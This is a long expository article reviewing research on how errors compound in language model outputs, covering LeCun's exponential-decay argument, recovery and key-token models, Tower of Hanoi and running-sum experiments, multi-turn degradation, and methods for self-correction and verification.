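Letting the error rate vary only partly weakens the argument. The chance of a flawless answer is then the product of all the terms (1 − *e*ₜ), where *e*ₜ is the error rate at token *t*. This product still falls to zero as the answer gets longer, unless the rates shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Even slower shrinking can help a great deal. If the rate is 1% at the first token, 0.5% at the second, 0.33% at the third and so on, an answer of a million tokens is flawless about 87% of the time. But if the rate levels off at any value above zero, the chance of a flawless answer eventually declines exponentially.

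The rate can also rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error makes later ones more likely. If *q* is the error rate after a clean start and *c* is the strength of this effect, the rate at step *t* is about

*q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹

With *q* at 0.1% and *c* at 1%, the error rate reaches 0.27% at step 100 and about 2% at step 300. The paper offers this only as an intuition and does not estimate *q* or *c* from data. Researchers call the tendency self-conditioning, and LeCun's formula may underestimate the number of errors in a long text by a model that has it.

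The argument depends less on errors being independent than LeCun's caveat suggests. The chance that a whole answer is right is the chance that the first token is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. If *e* is the chance of a mistake when everything so far is correct, the formula holds even if errors strongly affect one another.

Estimating *e* by counting errors in finished texts can be misleading. Suppose a model makes an average of ten errors per 1,000-token answer, which suggests that *e* is 1%. If the errors are independent, almost every answer contains at least one. But the average would be the same if one answer in ten contained 100 errors and the other nine contained none. Then 90% of the answers would be flawless, whereas the formula, with *e* at 1%, predicts 0.004%. Errors cluster in this way when they follow from an earlier error,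 like the moves after the imaginary capture of the queen.

### Recovery

The assumption that errors are permanent makes by far the largest difference. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of getting back on track after an error. He has not published results, but the arithmetic is easy.

Suppose that at each step a model goes off track with probability 0.01 if it is on track, and returns with probability 0.2 if it is off track. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If *x* is the share of time spent on track, then 0.01*x* = 0.2(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. If the model starts on track, its probability of being on track falls close to this level within about 20 steps and stays there.

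| Steps | On track, no recovery | On track, recovery rate 0.01 | On track, recovery rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

Even with a recovery rate of 0.01, where a detour lasts 100 steps on average, the chance of being on track levels off at half, however long the text gets. The chance of never having left the track is still 0.004% after 1,000 steps in all three columns. The formula is therefore right about the chance of a flawless record, but with recovery, a flawless record is unnecessary if only the end state counts.

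Errors in a model's written working usually don't matter if the final answer is right. A model multiplying 47,323 by 19,223 can get a row wrong, notice that the total looks too small, redo the row and still give the user the right product. All nine digits of the product must be right, but the product is much shorter than the working. Similarly, a model can fill pages with failed attempts at a proof, as long as every line of the version it submits to Lean is valid.

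Actions are different because some cannot be undone. In Blocksworld, the hand can lift a misplaced block off again, but a Sokoban player cannot pull a box out of a corner. An agent that has paid the wrong person or deleted the only copy of a file likewise cannot undo the mistake by acknowledging it. For such tasks the formula still applies, but the exponent is the number of irreversible steps instead of the number of tokens.

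A reply to *Contra LeCun* points out that models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. The probability of error therefore rises and then falls, which could not happen if errors only accumulated. This refutes the claim that every additional token makes a correct final answer less likely. It does not show how often models recover, which determines whether they spend 95% of their time on track or 5%.

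The commenter with the chess example accepted this but argued instead that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, a long text by the model becomes exponentially less probable as a piece of human writing. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats this argument and adds that a model cannot undo an early error by itself.

The mathematics is sound, but improbable text need not be wrong. If each word a columnist writes is on average 1% less probable under another columnist's habits than under her own, a 1,000-word column is only about 0.004% as probable under the other's habits as under hers, yet it may still be a good column. A model also doesn't have to roll back and delete a wrong token if it can stop relying on it.

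### Whether only a few tokens matter

*Beyond Exponential Decay*, by Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, attacks the formula from another direction. They argue that most tokens hardly matter, because grammar and the surrounding text almost determine them. Errors are dangerous only at a few key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. If an answer of *n* tokens has *k* key ones, it is correct with probability

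(1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where *e*ₖₑᵧ and *e*ₙₒₙ are the error rates at key tokens and at all others. Take a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and suppose the other tokens are always right. The answer is then correct about 40% of the time, instead of 0.004%.

The reliability of longer answers depends on how fast *k* grows. If an answer never needs more than 90 key decisions, its reliability stops falling at 40%. If *k* grows with the logarithm of the length, reliability falls as a power of *n*, which is much slower than exponential decline. But if the key tokens are always 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential, with a half-life of about 766 tokens instead of 69. At 10,000 tokens, only about 0.01% of answers would be correct.

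Arbuzov and colleagues assume that *k* grows more slowly than the text. Their main evidence is a study which found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context, a share they describe as small and stable. But if the share is stable, *k* grows in proportion to the text and the decline stays exponential. The study also measured which tokens become easier to predict when the model can see far back, and these are not necessarily the tokens where an error would ruin the text. For example, a missing "not" can ruin an argument even when the word depends on nothing more than a sentence away.

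Some of their other evidence concerns how far software can compress a model's input, which has little to do with errors in its output. They also cite the 17.9-point gain from majority voting on GSM8K and claim that voting would not help if errors compounded uniformly. But voting would still help if the wrong answers varied enough that the correct one remained the most common.

They concede that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The idea is plausible, and the long sums tested by Bie and colleagues partly fit it, because the risky places were the borderline carries, roughly one column in five. But the number of those carries grows in proportion to the length of the sum, so for addition the two-rate model only slows the exponential decline. An essay that elaborates one main claim may be more likely to depend on a limited number of key decisions.

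### A reliability theorem from 2026

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a more formal version of the argument for exponential decline. An output counts as acceptable if its distance from a reference answer is within some tolerance. The distance measure can ignore differences in wording, and for computer code it could be the number of failed tests. This removes one weakness of LeCun's formula, which leaves unclear whether a harmless synonym counts as an error.

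Majumdar then assumes that while the output is still acceptable, each new token has a probability of at least ε of pushing it beyond the tolerance. The probability that an output of *L* tokens is acceptable is therefore at most e^(−ε*L*), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. With ε at 0.1% and *L* at 1,000, this limit is 37%, the same as LeCun's formula gives. Errors that stay within the tolerance make later failure more likely, because they use up part of it.

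The proof also assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference. In Majumdar's words, an earlier error "is not undone by later tokens". This is reasonable for a document in which every sentence counts, but false if the distance depends only on the final answer, because a model that corrects a wrong draft gets closer to the reference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most written working, and it isn't evidence that recovery is impossible, because the proof assumes it is.

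The lower limit ε is also an assumption, which Majumdar bases on the ambiguity of the task. A request for a poem has many possible answers, and no amount of training lets a model know which one the reader has in mind. In arithmetic, formal proof and fully specified programming, the question determines what counts as correct, and Majumdar puts the maximum reliability for these tasks at 100%. The theorem allows better training to keep reducing ε for such tasks.

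Majumdar also argues that the structure of a text affects how errors spread. The constraints on code, such as matching brackets and consistent types, are largely local, so an error tends to do damage nearby and a program can catch it early. In a poem, a badly chosen word can clash with a rhyme or an image many lines later. A perfect verifier that checks the text as it grows and replaces faulty passages would limit the damage from errors, but only in texts whose quality it can judge before they are finished.

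### How small gains lengthen tasks

For a task in which every step must be right, the formula also gives the longest feasible length. Let *p* be the step accuracy, the share of single steps carried out correctly, and let *s* be the success rate someone requires for the whole task. A task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon length:

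*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

When accuracy is high, the horizon at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The commenter on *Contra LeCun* objected that even such an outstanding improvement "merely doubles" the length of a coherent text. But ten halvings of the error rate make the horizon about 1,000 times longer.

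The gains are easy to miss on a benchmark that scores single steps. Going from 99.9% to 99.95% extends the horizon from 693 steps to 1,386, but most tests are too noisy to detect a change of a twentieth of a percentage point. Going from 90% to 99% is a much larger gain in accuracy, yet it adds only about 62 steps. Someone who measures progress on short tasks may therefore conclude that it has nearly stopped while the length of feasible tasks is still doubling.

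As the right-hand column shows, at any given step accuracy, a task that has to succeed 99% of the time can be only about one seventieth as long as one that may fail half the time. A model that succeeds half the time on 693-step tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks of ten steps or fewer.

These figures all assume that step accuracy is constant and that the model never recovers from an error. A model that corrects its own mistakes can complete longer tasks than the table suggests, and one whose accuracy falls as the text grows will complete only shorter ones. Only measurement can show whether step accuracy stays constant in real models.

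### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars to develop a different kind of system. At Brown University on 1 April 2026, he still called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) does not mention the formula, and he does not include it in the three limitations he lists in his interview with Manyika from the same year.

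LeCun's main argument now concerns world models, which predict how a proposed action would change the current state of the world. At Brown, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which makes them a bad and possibly dangerous way to choose actions. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, he adds that nobody can list the probabilities of all possible next frames of a video, as a language model does for all possible next tokens. A system that learns from video should therefore ignore unpredictable details and predict a more abstract description of the scene.

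None of this depends on (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For worlds described in words, the claim about predicting outcomes is too strong. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly gave the effects of 89% of actions in IBM's planning tests, and newer models write valid plans with hundreds of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Such tests do not involve cameras, robots or objects that slip, so they are little evidence for or against what LeCun says about the physical world.

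He also objects that models can fail on unusual questions. In the 2024 interview he estimated that training on people's questions might cover 80% of what they ask, but would leave out an enormous number of other prompts. In 2026 he repeated the point, saying that a system which seems very smart can suddenly look stupid because nobody trained it on a particular version of a question. This objection is about how well models generalise, and it applies equally to answers of one token and of 10,000. Results on planning problems with random names and on new Olympiad problems show that reasoning models can handle much that they have not seen before, though the drop in GPT-5's score with random names shows that unfamiliar wording still reduces accuracy.

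The formula would in any case be a weak reason to prefer the systems LeCun wants to build, because it applies to any process with many steps and no error correction, including long division by hand. The planner on LeCun's slides applies its world model repeatedly, feeding each predicted state into the next prediction, so its errors can accumulate too. He proposes a hierarchy in which the higher levels leave out detail and predict further ahead. A trip from New York to Paris, for example, starts as two subgoals, getting to the airport and catching a plane, instead of millions of muscle movements. That would reduce the number of steps in the exponent, but a language model can do something similar by outlining a long task before working on the parts.

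## Accuracy measured step by step over long tasks

In 2025 researchers began testing whether models stay equally accurate at every step of a task, as the horizon formula assumes. They used tasks simple enough for a program to mark. Much of the interest in these tests came from a dispute that year over an old puzzle.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move all the smaller ones to the spare peg, then later move them all again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take 7, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

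In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others: River Crossing, a version of Blocksworld, and Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. Each puzzle keeps the same rules as it grows, so the researchers could raise the difficulty by increasing its size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, allowed each up to 64,000 tokens, and collected 25 answers at every size. A simulator checked each move.

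On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the solution algorithm, they failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

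In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers precisely to do long, tedious calculations reliably.

### The replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, raised three objections. The first was that the models reached their output limit, or stopped because they expected to reach it. In one replication, a model stopped after writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But at ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for about 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine.

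Length limits explain little of the result. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so moves with ten. A wish to keep the answer short does not explain a mistake that early. In a replication with similar models, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the output limit never cut an answer off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still failed from around eight disks.

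The second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds three, yet the original paper had counted the models' answers to such problems as failures. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, but did worst with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves are safe. It could write out longer solutions, so its difficulty with these problems was finding one.

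Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs probably appear in the training data, and compared the request to a student asking to use software in an integration exam. This is a reasonable objection to treating the code as evidence of reasoning. But a model that can state the algorithm and cannot follow it for 255 moves has trouble carrying out a plan rather than finding one. The experiment with the supplied algorithm suggests the same, because the algorithm didn't help, as it should have if the obstacle had been finding the method.

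### Why the fall is so steep

Accuracy can collapse as disks are added even if the model is equally good at every move. Suppose it gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 97% |
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They took sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they reasoned that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually. On the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. But as with long multiplication, occasional slips can also cause a sudden collapse in a model that does follow the algorithm, as the table shows.

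A constant error rate does not fit all the evidence either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. If the chance of error were the same on every move, adding disks would not make the first error come sooner.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up. When the network looks for the few tokens it needs, it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. The total error grows with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the error can push the output. With two directions, the accuracy on a task of length *c* is

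1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Accuracy stays high for longer than it would with a constant error rate, then drops more sharply.

They tested this on the first *c* moves of a ten-disk tower, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt also gave a rule for choosing the disk, based on the position of the last 1 in the move's number when written in binary. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became much less accurate as *c* grew, and the formula matched the decline well. A model that assumed independent errors at a constant rate fit poorly.

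The formula also worked on most of their other tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt specified a procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. A good fit with two adjustable numbers is only indirect evidence about attention, but it shows that the steep decline can be explained without a separate "collapse of reasoning".

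Errors can also concentrate on a few steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and had them make each move in a separate call, with only the current position in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. A majority vote among several attempts removes most such errors, and a system built on this idea has completed more than a million moves. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were almost always right, but on the larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time, so a vote on those steps picks the wrong move. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they probably reflect what each model learned more than the puzzle itself.

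### Execution without planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "table" is 34 and "river" is −12, the correct totals after the user names them in that order are 34 and then 22. The list supplies the knowledge and the user's words supply the plan, so the model only has to look up each number and add it.

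Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by even the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result at turn 15, but accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. Bigger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though much smaller ones could already do a single step.

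Accuracy probably declined either because the context was getting longer or because the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong.

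With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. This self-conditioning affected even the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it occurs because models are trained to predict likely text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

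Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

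### How much a model can do in one turn

In another experiment, the model received many words in a single turn and had to give their total. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. Sinha and colleagues then looked for the longest list on which each reasoning model was right at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate that length would imply if every step were equally likely to go wrong and no error could be corrected.

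| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These lengths are not directly comparable with horizons at 50% success, which would be longer. The task is also easier than a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before, because a model can add up parts of the list separately. The implied rates do not measure single steps either, since a reasoning model may notice and fix a mistake before it answers.

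The results support part of LeCun's argument. Models that are nearly perfect at one step do fail when they have to repeat it, and the error rate of models without reasoning rises as they go, which is worse than his formula assumes. *LUMINA* (2026) reports a similar gap in simple simulated worlds, where Qwen3 models got more than 60% of steps right on tasks they almost never completed. But reasoning models showed no self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' test, even though they also write one token at a time. GPT-5's 2,176 steps are evidence against the claim that autoregressive models break down at short lengths regardless of training. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, which further training might change, rather than inherent properties of transformers.

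### Which part of a long task fails

A single error rate can hide large differences between the parts of a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row with reasoning off. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

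In 20 runs on one computer, the counter was right all 8,000 times. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%. For spotting duplicates, the rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of these errors were missed duplicates of codes from 150 or more records earlier. Others were false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. The model was no worse in the second half at recognising codes it had seen 5 or 40 records before, so it had not become less accurate at everything.

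When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's counter went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in the model's earlier answer, and the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. The model returned to the right number within two steps when each new message included the true count.

This differs from self-conditioning because the planted error caused no new mistakes. The model kept adding one correctly, but it continued from the wrong number even though its earlier, correct counts were still in the context.

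Reasoning models can carry more complicated information from step to step. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. Exact tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one tool call to the next, 196 times. At 99% accuracy per call, 14% of runs would succeed. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer on one provider's servers, 21 were right, or about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs there gave no answer because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run, so the success rate among completed runs overstates the model's reliability.

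Runs usually failed unless the model's earlier reasoning stayed in its context. Copying that reasoning into the model's ordinary replies instead did not help. Discarding earlier reasoning is therefore not a general fix for accumulated errors, although the Qwen3 models had managed the running-sum task without it. Some of the failures were also systematic. In seven long runs, gpt-oss-120b skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the calculation's 64 rounds.

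Newer models have done better on long sums. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly added 19 of 20 pairs of 1,000-digit numbers. Each sum has about 1,000 columns, so the same simple calculation gives roughly one uncorrected error per 20,000 columns, though 20 sums are too few for a precise estimate.

### Long projects and conversations

Errors are harder to count in everyday work, where several answers may be acceptable and the user's wishes may change, but they still carry over from one stage to the next. In the data-analysis tasks of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), problems with remembering or updating earlier work accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's wrong turns and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. In the largest group, the turn was correct in itself but relied on an earlier wrong result. *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 79% and 96% of a Qwen3-8B agent's runs on two sets of tool-use tasks, and the agent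 recovered from few of them.

Even short conversations can lower a model's performance. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which performance fell by an average of 39% when users revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once. The study attributed the drop to models answering too early and then relying on their earlier answers. In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell quickly over a chain of questions when the conversation history contained the model's own answers, and held up better when it contained correct ones.

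Newer models still have this weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, reports drops of up to about 30% when users changed their requests during the conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting models look up documents does not remove the problem. The best search method improved the answers but also had the largest drop when a question was spread over several turns instead of asked all at once.

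Answer quality does not always keep falling, however. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and another model scored the answers out of 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, but both then roughly levelled off. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so the first drop is weak evidence of accumulating errors.

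Programming gives a clearer measure, because tests can show whether code that worked earlier still works. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks whose requirements grew over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later turns rarely restored it.

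## How models and systems detect and repair errors

A language model rereading its own answer has no equivalent of the failed test that alerts a programmer to a mistake. In 2023, rereading usually introduced more errors than it fixed.

### Reviewing without feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in their answer, and answer again. On 200 of the GSM8K word problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama 2's score fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Earlier papers had reported gains, but their software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was right. Using the key this way raised GPT-4's score to 97.5%. But someone who has the key doesn't need the model, and the key prevents the model from changing right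 answers to wrong ones, which was the main problem.

A model that gets 95% of questions right has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so reviewing its answers helps only if it fixes wrong ones at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without reasoning reviewed their answers to materials-science questions. They improved 233 answers and spoiled 342. In about 70% of the spoiled cases, the model had objected to a fault that wasn't there.

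Huang and colleagues found that having copies of a model criticise one another was less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same number of responses. A debate among three copies of GPT-3.5, with nine responses in all, got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right, while a majority vote over nine separate answers got 88.2%.

Part of the trouble is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

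1 − (accuracy after its own mistake ÷ accuracy after the user's mistake)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when the mistakes are its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could evidently fix many of the mistakes, and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

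Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In standard collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer polished replies. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

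Tests with planted mistakes probably overstate the blind spot in ordinary use. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. This barely worked, for two reasons. The examples contained mistakes made by an older version of the model, and the trained model made different ones. The model also learned to leave its first answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the same habit, because giving the best possible first answer and then repeating it earns as much reward as correcting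 a worse one.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to fix. In the second stage both answers earn rewards, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark:

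| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Examples of corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. It first computed 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On review it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, got 24, and correctly answered 3. But most of SCoRe's benefit, shown in the last column of the table, came from the model learning when not to change its answer.

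SCoRe still needs a prompt that asks the model to review its answer, and Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of review. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed no such prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model began to re-examine its working in the middle of a chain of thought, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training. Because the reward depends on the final answer, a chain that corrects its mistake gets the full reward, while one that leaves the mistake in usually gets none. This training can therefore favour self-correction without anyone demonstrating it.

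In Tsui's test, reasoning models had little or no blind spot. When mistakes were planted in its own text, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% of the time with reasoning on. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran a larger test on nine open reasoning models. They interrupted the models' own correct chains of thought at five points and inserted a false step, an invented fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia or another disturbance. In nearly all cases, most of the continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early interruptions did more damage.

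Recovery could make a disturbed chain more than three times its normal length. Rewording a chain without changing its content also lowered accuracy, apparently because the rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check".

This is strong evidence against LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent. In the two-state model of recovery, it corresponds to a high chance of recovering from an error. But the figures are probably too favourable, because the test included only problems that all nine models had already solved. An error inserted by someone else may also be easier to notice than one that comes from the model's own misunderstanding.

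### Mistakes that reasoning models keep

Reasoning models often keep checking after they reach an answer, but this rarely corrects a wrong one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) marked every point where eight reasoning models reached an answer in their reasoning on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the passages after the first answer confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of these passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

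These figures don't include corrections a model makes before it first states an answer. *FoE* (2026) suggests that most of the useful repair happens before then. Within the first solution in a chain, 67.1% of the model's responses to its errors were real corrections. In later solutions to the same problem, corrections in name only and refusals to correct became more common than real corrections.

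Judging whole arguments remains difficult too. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly judged 44.1% of another model's flawed arguments but only 17.3% of its own.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) tested four fairly small models without reasoning training. The models mainly struggled to notice errors while writing, but even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. When the researchers inserted a statement of low confidence into the text, the models tended to abandon the incorrect approach, so a separate error-detection program might help them.

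*TuringSpace* (2026) tested open reasoning models on interactive visual puzzles. When a model failed, it had usually misread the screen in the first few steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on that error. Sometimes a model later worked out the correct solution but still returned to its first interpretation and made up evidence for it. Longer reasoning helps little if the model doesn't check the screen again.

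All these methods leave the mistake in the text and rely on the model to correct it later. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* instead trains models with a procedure that deletes text. The procedure divides the output into segments and measures the model's uncertainty about the tokens in each. If the uncertainty is too high, the procedure erases the segment and the model rewrites it from the same starting point. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 57.5% on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 53.8% for the best rival training method. But uncertainty is only a rough sign of error, and the procedure misses mistakes that the model is confident about.

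### Tests, proof checkers and retries

An outside verifier makes repair much simpler, because the model no longer has to detect its own errors. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 20%, that chance is 89% for ten attempts and almost 99% for twenty. The verifier then picks out the attempt that worked. Lean does this for proofs, and a test suite does it for code, though less completely.

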